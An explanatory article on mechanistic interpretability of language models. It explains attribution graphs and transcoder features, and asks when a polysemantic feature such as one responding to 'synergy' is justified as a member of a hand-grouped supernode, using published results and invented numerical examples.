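# Polysemantic Features in Grouped Explanations of Language Models: When Including Unrelated Features Is Justified

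## What are features, attribution graphs and supernodes?

A supernode is a group of units inside a language model that researchers label and treat as one unit when they explain how the model reached an answer. Supernodes are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to describe a neural network's computation in terms people can follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses them to explain why a small model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One supernode contains units that respond to Michael Jordan, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". To judge whether that unit belongs in the group, readers need to know what the units are and how researchers connect them.

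In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The output alone doesn't show whether the model did the same or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

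### Neurons and superposition

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a network that processes tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with many neurons, simple units that each output one number. The obvious way to find a Texas step would be to look for a Texas neuron.

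This usually fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

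The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons. Because there are more directions than neurons, the directions overlap somewhat. This still works because concepts are sparse. Nearly every concept, such as Texas, is irrelevant to almost all text, so few overlapping concepts are present at once. Under this hypothesis, each neuron takes part in many directions, so it looks like a jumble of concepts when viewed alone.

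Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activity so sparse that superposition was impossible, and they still found polysemantic neurons. Such neurons can reduce a model's loss, as their toy example shows. In it, exactly one of four equally common patterns is present at a time, and that pattern determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the model is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two patterns, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

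Researchers now dispute how bad neurons are as units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as those of the learned units meant to replace neurons. The mixture of meanings appears when one also samples weaker activations, so whether a unit looks polysemantic depends partly on how weak the sampled activations are.

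### From neurons to features

If concepts are directions, one can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this with an encoder, which turns a vector x of neuron activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from the list:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activation that pushes most fᵢ to zero. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely. A feature is a unit that a sparse coding model learns and that is active on few inputs. Researchers use features to describe the language model's computation. They label each one by reading the text samples that activate it and listing the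 tokens it makes more likely.

An autoencoder describes a state of the network, but following a computation requires a description of its steps. For this, researchers train a transcoder to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so that it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

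Many of these features have a clear meaning, but some remain polysemantic, like the one for "synergy" and Michael Jordan. This is unsurprising because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and contains no term for having a single meaning. A feature that covers two rare patterns can do well on this objective if the patterns hardly ever occur together. Dictionary size probably matters as well, since Ameisen and colleagues say that their dictionaries are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model might represent. They also note that weak activations of a feature are often polysemantic, much as with neurons.

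Another possibility is that some features are mixed because they copy mixed neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features closely match single neurons. In late layers, these features make up roughly half of all feature activity. However, in the layer they examined, such features fire only about a third as often as their neurons, so they may lose some of the mixture. It is unclear how much this explains a particular case like "synergy".

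### The replacement model

Researchers can build a replacement model by swapping the original model's MLP layers for the features of a trained transcoder. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. This match rate is respectable for such a large change to the model, but it is much too low for explaining one particular answer, because an explanation of "Austin" is no use if the replacement outputs "Houston".

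For each prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model with two adjustments. They measure the gap between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output at every layer and token position, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from every other, and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original model on that prompt. These adjustments force the activations and outputs to match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

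The freezing makes the interactions between features linear, meaning they involve only multiplication and addition. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph lays out this computation for one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings (the vectors with which the prompt enters the network), the active features at each position, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which carry the gaps that the transcoder left. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

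A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. The weight w adds up every linear route from what the source writes to what the target reads, whether directly through the residual stream or through frozen attention. Embeddings and error nodes have no activation, so for them the calculation uses their vectors directly.

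A feature's pre-activation, the quantity to which its threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges:

h(t) = Σₛ A(s→t)

Suppose a "Texas" feature has three inputs, with invented numbers. A "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0, a "state" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.2 contributes 0.6, and an error node contributes −0.3. The pre-activation is the sum, 2.3, and most of it comes from the Dallas feature. If the threshold is 1, the Texas feature is active. This split is exact for the pre-activation but not for the activation after the threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to diffusion models, points out that the split is also informative when the feature stays off.

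In the real graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that Dallas features promote Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote features for saying "Austin". The graph contains both this two-step route and a shortcut, so both candidate explanations were partly correct.

Because attention is frozen, the graph can show information about Dallas arriving at the end of the prompt, but not why the attention layers moved it there. Sometimes the missing part is the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended linked the answer "B" to features for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model picked 1945. Error nodes also leave gaps, since they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own and no readable meaning. On a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an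 error node, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its origin.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence from prompt to output that travels along paths without error nodes. It is much stricter, because a single error node excludes the whole path. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, report averages of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts, with their best transcoder for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. Some later work uses the same names for different scores, such as those in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which count a feature as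 explained only if someone has placed it in a group. The original scores count every feature as explained, even one that nobody can interpret, so a high score does not show that each feature has one clear meaning.

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model and gives hypotheses about the original model. The two models can use different mechanisms even when all their numbers match. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with one transcoder per layer contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in sequence. The cross-layer graph collapses them into features in layer 1, which hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model has such a chain, the cross-layer graph has missed it.

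Researchers test the hypotheses with interventions, in which they change the activation of features inside the original model and measure the effects. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching off the first. This is good evidence for the graphs in general, but a particular edge could still easily be wrong. They also found that disturbances spread through the two models in fairly similar ways one layer later, but the match got considerably worse over several layers. On the Dallas prompt, the interventions broadly confirmed the two-step route.

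### Pruning and supernodes

Even a short prompt produces a large graph. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt, about the length of the Dallas one, produces over two thousand feature nodes. The graph can have millions of edges.

Pruning removes most of this. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix Â. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and adding up the paths of every length gives the influence of each node on each other node:

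B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm then ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. Next, it keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in five hundred. Ameisen and colleagues admit that the thresholds are arbitrary, and the choice matters a good deal. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, keeping 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and keeping 70% left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. Pruning doesn't depend on what features mean, so a feature that mostly responds to something unrelated stays in the graph if its influence on the output is large enough.

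Even after pruning, a graph often has too many separately labelled features for a reader to hold in mind as an explanation of one word. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A very strict threshold, which kept only 40% of the influence, left 42 features. At 70%, their graphs for a range of other prompts had around 585 features each. Many of these features look alike, partly because large dictionaries tend to break one concept into several narrower features, which is called feature splitting.

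So researchers group them into supernodes. A supernode is a set of graph nodes that they treat and label as one unit, and the features in it are called its members. In the Dallas graph, several features related to Texas become one box labelled "Texas", and the explanation shrinks to a handful of boxes and arrows. In 15 graphs that people had grouped by hand, Patel and colleagues counted an average of about 34 grouped features in six or seven supernodes. Grouping a full graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours and relies on judgement about which features play a similar role.

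A supernode's members are features at particular token positions in one prompt, and the grouping holds only for that prompt. A feature in the "Texas" supernode here may belong in a different supernode, or in none, when the model answers another question.

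## Which features do researchers group, and on what grounds?

Ameisen and colleagues group features that share a facet relevant to their role on the prompt. A facet is one aspect of what a feature responds to or promotes. The word "digital", for example, has a meaning, a spelling and a first letter, any of which could matter for some answer. Two features with different meanings can therefore belong in the same group, as long as the facet they share helps to produce the answer.

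Researchers group features partly to make graphs readable. Ameisen and colleagues also think that a single feature often contributes only partly to one component of the mechanism, so a group can describe the component more completely than any of its members. The members of a group, or supernode, range from near-copies of each other to features that seem to have almost nothing in common.

### The "Digital" features

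In the simplest case, the 18-layer research model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", which it gives a 99% probability. In the attribution graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for saying each word's first letter in the right place. These promote features for saying "DAG".

Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The differences between them could matter on another prompt, but on this one only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one supernode, "Digital".

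The three features in the group, all in layer 1, contribute unequally to a later feature for saying "DA". In the interactive graph that Ameisen and colleagues published, the strengths of these connections are 0.098, 0.045 and 0.017. A layer 9 feature for "digital" in compound nouns feeds the same target with a strength of 0.016 but is not in the group. The researchers don't explain why they left it out. It may be active at a different token, or they may have thought it too specialised. Its low strength is unlikely to be the reason, since the weakest member of the group is hardly stronger.

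The neighbouring "Analytics" group is a little looser. Four of its features feed the same "DA" feature. The strongest, at 0.083, is labelled "analyses", and the other three have strengths between 0.047 and 0.065. "Analyses" is not the word in the prompt, but this does no harm because it also starts with A.

Groups on the output side vary in the same way. The supernode for outputting an acronym that starts with D has six features, one of which promotes D as either the first or the second letter. The supernode for outputting A as the second letter has only one feature, so calling it a group is only a convention.

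### The Michael Jordan supernode

The second case is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for which the same model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and leads to features for naming a sport, which promote basketball, football and other sports alike. The other starts from the Michael Jordan supernode and leads to features related to basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". On this account, the Michael Jordan supernode makes the model choose basketball over other sports.

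Its members are a mixed lot. Ameisen and colleagues put into it:

- features sensitive to "Michael"
- a layer-1 feature that already responds to the pair of tokens "Michael Jordan"
- features for other celebrities
- polysemantic features that respond to "Michael Jordan" and to unrelated concepts

They say the supernode mixes features because a complex set of mechanisms seems to contribute information about Michael Jordan at the token "Jordan". The supernode therefore represents a process of recognising a person more than a single concept. A "Michael" feature is an input to that process, while the feature for the full name is closer to its result.

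The reason for including the features for other celebrities is less clear. These features could help by marking the name as a famous person's, or perhaps a famous athlete's. But fame by itself doesn't favour basketball over football. Ameisen and colleagues name the shared facet exactly for the "Digital" group, so a reader can check it, but they leave the reader to infer which facet the celebrity features share with the prompt.

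Ameisen and colleagues use a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan" as their example of a polysemantic feature they chose to include. Their one-sentence justification is that such features may join a supernode as long as they share a facet relevant to the prompt.

### How far members can differ

The members in these two cases differ in how much of their activity fits the group.

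Near-duplicates, such as the three "digital" features, activate almost only on the word in their label. A researcher who missed one would describe a slightly weaker group but give the same explanation.

Other members respond to something related but broader or different, as the "analyses", "Michael" and celebrity features do. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the sum 36+59, one feature responds to numbers that end in 6, but also to the word "six" and to "June", the sixth month. Only its response to the final digit matters for the sum, and its other responses are easy to connect to that digit.

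It is sometimes unclear whether related features belong together in the model or only in the explanation. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, describes how models predict a word that rhymes with "bent". The models appear to use features for the rhyme itself, along with features that promote words ending in "-nt", in "-en" and in "-es", even though words ending in "-es" don't rhyme with "bent". The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the models combine several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into odd pieces, and a supernode labelled "rhymes with bent" would look reasonable in either case.

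The "synergy" feature is different because its main meaning has no visible connection to the group. The texts that activate it most strongly are presumably about synergy, so someone who sorted features by their strongest examples would not put it in the Michael Jordan group. Including it is harder to justify because the grounds have to come from what the feature does on this one prompt.

The boundary between a broad feature and a polysemantic one is not sharp, because people have to judge whether the things a feature responds to are related. Perhaps "synergy" and "Michael Jordan" both appear in writing about teamwork, and the feature responds to something they share. It would then be an unusually broad feature, and including it would need much less defence. But Ameisen and colleagues treat the two concepts as unrelated, and nothing in their description of the feature suggests a link.

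### The stated criteria

Ameisen and colleagues say that their strategy depends on the analysis at hand. They name several kinds of similarity that can justify a group:

- Similar contexts: the features are active on similar text.
- Similar embedding or logit effects: the same prompt tokens excite the features directly, or the features directly promote the same output tokens.
- Similar edges: the features receive input from the same nodes in the graph, or send output to the same ones.

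The grounds for grouping features depend on what the researchers want to claim about the mechanism. If a prompt asked how a digital camera stores its pictures, the first letter of "digital" would be irrelevant, and the three "digital" features might belong in a group with features for computers. On the acronym prompt, a feature for computers wouldn't belong with them, because "computer" doesn't start with D.

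The quality of the evidence also depends on the subject. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 possible prompts, so they can compare two features on every input in that domain. Nobody can list every text that would activate a Michael Jordan feature, so "similar contexts" in that case means that the samples of text looked similar to the person who read them.

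Ameisen and colleagues also generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other, and they want the members' effects on later nodes to have the same sign.

The condition that grouped features promote each other can't hold literally, because edges between features run only from earlier layers to later ones. A sensible reading is that members in earlier layers should promote members in later layers. The three "Digital" features still don't meet this condition, because they are all in layer 1 and can't have edges between them. The group for saying D can meet it, since it has members in layers 11, 12 and 13. Promotion between members is therefore a useful sign that features work together, but a group can be reasonable without it.

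The condition on signs has a clearer purpose. An explanation has one arrow from the Michael Jordan group to the basketball features, and that arrow would misdescribe the members' effects if some excited those features and others inhibited them.

The published graphs don't meet this condition everywhere either. In the acronym graph from Ameisen and colleagues, three members of the "Group" supernode have edges to the feature for saying "DA". Two are negative (−0.011 and −0.005) and one is positive (0.007). The mismatch hardly matters, because these effects are small and the supernode's role in the explanation is to supply the letter G. But it suggests that the researchers apply the condition to the effects they want to explain and tolerate exceptions elsewhere.

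It is not obvious which criteria the "synergy" feature meets. Its contexts only partly match those of the other members. If it belongs in the group, it must be because of its effects or its edges on this prompt, but the researchers mention neither in their one-sentence justification.

Researchers label features before grouping them, and for more abstract features they may also look at the neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. In their interface, a researcher groups nodes into a supernode by holding the G key and clicking on them. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groups they needed.

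### Subjective groups

Ameisen and colleagues call grouping features by hand "inherently somewhat subjective" and think it probably loses information. They say that the coherence of their groups, which they call supernodes, should be evaluated, but they did not try to quantify it. They say readers should check for themselves whether the groups make sense.

The same paper scores individual features with two automatic measures of interpretability and scores whole graphs for completeness, but it has no comparable score for the supernodes, which are what most readers see. The researchers also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the selected groups account for, because their diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as ones that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

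In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications" and their short feature labels as very rough. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. The well-known supernodes are therefore a favourable sample, and the features on a typical prompt may sort into groups much less neatly.

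The most serious worry about this kind of grouping is circularity. Researchers use the claim to decide which facet matters, use the facet to choose which features go into the group, and then present the group as support for the claim. Someone who expects a Michael Jordan step could collect whatever features fit that expectation and ignore the rest. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a workflow that also starts from an expectation. Users of Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, first build a smaller graph around their hypothesis about the model's reasoning, then group the features, and finally test the result by steering.

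This freedom is limited because researchers can only group features that are active on the prompt and influential enough to survive pruning, and because the edge weights are calculated without using labels. Anyone who doubts a group can inspect its members in the interactive graph. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not pick members based on those effects.

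These limits make it unlikely that a group is pure invention, but they leave some choice about which features belong in it. One careful researcher could include the celebrity features or the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan group, and another could leave them out. Both groups might pass the same test, because an intervention on a whole group can succeed even if one member contributes nothing.

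### Grouping by hand before and after 2025

Researchers sorted the units of neural networks by hand before attribution graphs existed. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues sorted neurons in a vision model into families, such as neurons that detect curves. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues grouped features by hand in sparse feature circuits, which explain how language models perform particular tasks.

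Grouping curve detectors into a family is a claim about the network in general, so researchers can test it on any number of images. A supernode applies only to its own prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues list as a drawback of their method. A second prompt about Michael Jordan may activate a different subset of the relevant features. The two supernodes may then share a label but not all of their members, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is using the same mechanism.

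The *Landscape* review, which appeared a few months after Anthropic's papers, lists as an open question whether researchers could make the grouping of supernodes more systematic or even automate it. It does not assess how reliable the manual groups are. By the time the review appeared, users had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia.

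## Why might a feature that mainly responds to something else belong in a group?

Ameisen and colleagues argue in one sentence that the "synergy" feature belongs in the Michael Jordan supernode because it shares a facet with the other features. A fuller defence follows from how they calculate edges. In the steps below, "stated" marks what is in their paper and "reconstructed" marks what the reader has to supply.

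1. On one prompt, the edge from a feature to a later feature is the first feature's activation there times a weight. (Stated.)
2. The weight depends on what the first feature writes, what the later feature reads and the attention patterns on that prompt. (Stated.)
3. So the other texts that activate the first feature have no bearing on the edge. (Reconstructed.)
4. A later feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and has a positive edge to a basketball feature, it is part of the cause of that feature's activity. (The sum is stated, and its use here is reconstructed.)
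5. A single feature often contributes only partly to a component of the mechanism, and a supernode should capture the component more completely. (Stated.)
6. Leaving out a feature that contributes to the Michael Jordan component would therefore understate it. (Reconstructed.)
7. A polysemantic feature may therefore join the group if it shares a facet relevant to the prompt. (Stated, but without these grounds.)

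The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 6. Promoting "basketball" can get a feature into the graph, but it doesn't determine the feature's group, since features for naming a sport also promote "basketball" and are in a different supernode. A feature belongs in the Michael Jordan group only if it promotes "basketball" because the prompt names him. The argument is also conditional, because the paper's text doesn't give the edges of the "synergy" feature.

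### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a mixed feature has an activation of 8 on "synergy" and 2 on "Michael Jordan". On the Jordan prompt, it and three other members of its group provide input to the same basketball feature. The numbers are invented.

| Member | Activation on this prompt | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "Michael" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
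| Other celebrities | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Synergy" and Michael Jordan | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The mixed feature's edge is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The calculation doesn't use the feature's activation on "synergy", so the edge would be the same if that activation were 80 instead of 8.

The four members together contribute 3.0. Without the mixed feature, the other three contribute 2.4, so the group looks a fifth weaker than it is. The omission matters even more if the basketball feature has a threshold of 2.5 and no other inputs, because the other three could not activate the basketball feature and an explanation that listed only them would not account for its activation.

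The mixed feature's outgoing edges measure its effect on this prompt. Its activation of only 2 doesn't show that the effect is weak, because the scale of a feature's activations is arbitrary. Doubling all of them and halving everything the feature writes would leave its outgoing edges the same. Comparing the 2 with the 8 does show what the feature mostly responds to.

The weight can also change from prompt to prompt. The part that runs directly through the residual stream is fixed, but the part that runs through attention depends on the attention patterns in that prompt. If the mixed feature is active at the token "Jordan" and the basketball feature at the end of the prompt, the whole connection runs through attention, so the weight between the same two features could be very different in another sentence.

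### Local role and general meaning

A feature that mainly responds to something else may belong in a group because its local role can differ from its general meaning. Its general meaning is what it responds to and promotes across all text, while its local role is what influences it and what it influences on one prompt. For example, a feature that is mostly about synergy across all text can still carry information about Michael Jordan on a particular prompt.

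Researchers need to know a feature's general meaning to predict what it will do on unseen text. But a supernode helps explain one answer, so a feature's role in producing that answer matters more than its general meaning does.

The local role can still be hard to identify from a single prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a feature that could be mistaken for a detector of the word "is", but its activity on the original prompt and five others suggested that it promotes the output "capital". A researcher who looked only at the token where it was active would have put it in the wrong group. Evidence from other prompts therefore helps show what a feature does on this one, even though those prompts don't affect the feature's edges in this prompt's graph.

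### Weak activations may be noise

A critic could fairly object that a feature's weak response to "Michael Jordan" may not mean anything, and so may not justify including the feature in a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues say that small activations are often polysemantic, and they account for this elsewhere in the same paper. When they average the connections between features over many texts, they weight each case by the activation of the receiving feature, so that weakly active features count for less.

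Superposition is a reason to be suspicious of the mixed feature. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so activating one also activates others to a lesser extent. The mixed feature might respond to "Michael Jordan" only because its direction overlaps with that of a feature for him.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example of a feature that has no clear meaning at low activations. When this transcoder feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, is in the top seven tenths of its activation range, it fires inside the documentation strings of Python code. Below that, it fires in all sorts of contexts.

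The objection that the response is "noise" could mean that it is accidental or that it has no effect. An accidental response doesn't weaken the argument for including the feature, because the model multiplies an accidental activation by the same weights as any other. If the response has no effect, the edges can show this, and pruning will usually remove a feature with little influence.

Some evidence suggests that influence is a better guide than activation. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output, and its activation predicted it worst. They didn't report polysemantic features separately, so the result supports a general rule against judging features by activation alone.

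Quirke and colleagues also tested whether interpretable features matter more. They sorted features into bins by how well an automatic description predicted their activity, kept the total number of activations per bin roughly equal, and removed one bin at a time. Almost all bins had nearly the same effect on the model's loss, except for two bins of very interpretable features. So across most of the range, a feature's importance to the model depended little on how clear its meaning was.

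They also tried to eliminate weak activations by training transcoders whose features are either fully on or fully off. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the reconstruction got worse. Some new features fired on more than half of all tokens and had no readable meaning, whereas no feature in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from the weak activations had moved into these features. If so, at least some of the apparent noise is information that the transcoder needs. However, their method also erases the difference between strong and very strong activations, which could have caused part of the damage.

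The objection is harder to answer when researchers select members by the sign of their effects. Suppose ten weakly active features push a basketball feature at random, five by +0.1 and five by −0.1, so that their effects cancel. Researchers generally want the members of a supernode to have effects of the same sign, so they might group only the five positive features and find a push of +0.5. Each edge would be correct, but the mechanism would be an artefact of the selection. Researchers therefore have good reason to look at all the mixed features active on "Jordan", including those that push against basketball, before adding the ones that push towards it.

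### The feature also writes what serves its other meaning

A feature has one activation at a time, which scales its entire output, so it can't add only the part that concerns Michael Jordan. If training shaped that output mostly for texts about synergy, most of what the feature adds to the residual stream on the Jordan prompt may have nothing to do with basketball. Including the feature in the group labels all of that output "Michael Jordan".

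The usual reply is that written information matters only if something reads it. Suppose the mixed feature also has a weight of 0.5 to a business jargon feature with a threshold of 3. On a text about synergy, the mixed feature contributes 8 × 0.5 = 4.0, which activates the jargon feature. On the Jordan prompt, it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and without other inputs the jargon feature stays off. The activation of 8 therefore matters here, but only on the synergy text.

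Ameisen and colleagues found many connections that seem to have no effect in practice. They sampled 1,000 features from graphs of addition prompts and examined their direct connections to all other features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest millionth of the weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. They caution that these connections might sometimes matter in a larger sample of text.

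So thresholds block much of the unwanted output, but not all of it. Output tokens have no threshold, so if the mixed feature directly promotes "teamwork", it makes that word slightly more likely after the Jordan prompt too. Small pushes can also add up, so four mixed features like this one would push the jargon feature by 4.0 and switch it on. If a researcher multiplies the whole group's activations by five, one such feature alone pushes it by 5.0, which is also enough.

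The objection therefore limits what the group's name covers, but it doesn't rule out including the feature. The name "Michael Jordan" describes why the features are grouped together but poorly describes everything they output.

### The polysemantic interference study

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features with unrelated meanings can affect each other's outputs. It uses sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features for two small open models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. It measures interference by the cosine similarity between two features' directions, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. It measures similarity of meaning by having a language model describe each feature and then comparing the descriptions numerically.

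They then looked for features that overlap in direction but not in meaning. For each target feature, they steered the model along another feature's direction and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved toward the target's typical tokens. They tested 180 targets with about 2,700 interfering features in Pythia-70M, and 480 targets with about 7,200 interfering features in GPT-2-Small.

Steering with the unrelated features moved the output toward the target, and moved it further when interference was higher. This held across four cutoffs for what counts as unrelated, from a similarity of 0.40 down to 0.15, and in regressions that controlled for similarity in meaning. In Pythia-70M, for example, steering with a feature for surnames made "Berlin" 2.5 percentage points more likely after "In the next week, we will go to".

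The size of these effects is less certain. Gong and colleagues tried steering strengths from −20 to 20 and kept the best result for each sentence, which exaggerates the effect of a typical steering strength. The effects were also roughly a hundred times smaller in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M, though the gap shrank to about tenfold when the researchers first filtered out targets that barely responded even to their own direction.

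In another of their experiments, they steered with gradients calculated from the tokens that most activate the interfering features, instead of with feature directions. The effects were about ten times larger but hardly depended on the degree of interference. The target's own gradient even worked less well than the gradients of the unrelated features. Overlap between directions therefore can't fully explain these effects.

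Gong and colleagues also put tokens associated with interfering features in front of prompts and counted how often this brought words of a target type into the model's top 30 predictions. They chose the tokens using the two small models and also tested them on larger ones. With place names as the target, the interfering tokens succeeded 28.2% of the time in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compared with 24.5% for random tokens and 37.2% for tokens associated with the target. But for scientific words in Pythia-70M, the interfering tokens did worse than random ones, at 23.1% compared with 28.6%. The researchers count only three of the eight word types as generalising strongly.

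They then asked whether the pairs were really unrelated. Two language models judged 459,229 pairs that had high interference, dissimilar meanings and counterparts in both small models. At least one of the judges found a plausible link in 27.7% of pairs. Some links were accidents of spelling, such as one between playing cards and an economics author named Card. The judges often disagreed about which pairs were related, so the percentage is only a rough guide. In a separate test, one model compared 3,800 high-interference pairs with low-interference pairs that were similarly close in meaning. It picked the high-interference pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

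The study offers support both for and against including the "synergy" feature. An unrelated meaning is a poor reason to assume that a feature has no effect on an answer, which helps the case for inclusion. But a group with a mixed feature may also push the output toward things unrelated to the group's name. The evidence for both points is indirect, because Gong and colleagues studied overlap between separate features, not two meanings within one feature, and they mostly tested strong artificial pushes. The study doesn't show how much a mixed feature contributes at its natural activation on an ordinary prompt.

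### Almost any two features share some facet

Requiring a shared facet is useless if any facet counts. "Synergy" and "Jordan" are both nouns, and both contain an R. A researcher could find something in common between the Michael Jordan group and nearly any feature active on the prompt.

The criterion in Ameisen and colleagues' paper is narrower, because the facet has to be relevant to the features' role on the prompt. They don't define relevance, but a reasonable test is whether the answer would change if that facet changed and the others stayed as similar as possible. In the acronym prompt, replacing "Digital" with "Dynamic" should still give "DAG", while replacing it with "Regional" should give "RAG", so the test correctly identifies the first letter as relevant.

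Replacing Michael Jordan with Tiger Woods keeps the fame and the athletic career, but the answer should change from basketball to golf. Replacing him with Magic Johnson should leave the answer unchanged, so the relevant facet may be playing basketball rather than being Jordan in particular. Being a noun fails the test because replacing his name with an arbitrary noun could easily change the answer.

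A facet can pass this test even if the mixed feature doesn't share it. For example, the feature might respond to the name "Jordan" in general, including the country. Researchers could check whether the feature stays active when the prompt names another basketball player or another Jordan.

We can check whether a feature belongs in a group by looking at its edges, without reading its label. If the mixed feature gets its input from the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" and sends its output to the same later nodes as the other members, it plays a similar part in the graph. Both inputs and outputs matter, because the features for naming a sport match the group only in their outputs.

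*ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping, compares features by both their inputs and their outputs, then combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. Two features with an input similarity of 0.1 and an output similarity of 0.9 get a combined score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

This answers much of the objection, because a facet such as being a noun doesn't produce matching edges. But researchers can't tell from the edges on a single prompt which facet connects the features. A celebrity feature and a Michael Jordan feature could have the same inputs and outputs on this prompt, and would differ only on a prompt about someone else. Researchers also have to interpret the later nodes before calling them basketball features, because only the words in the prompt and the output tokens can be understood without interpretation.

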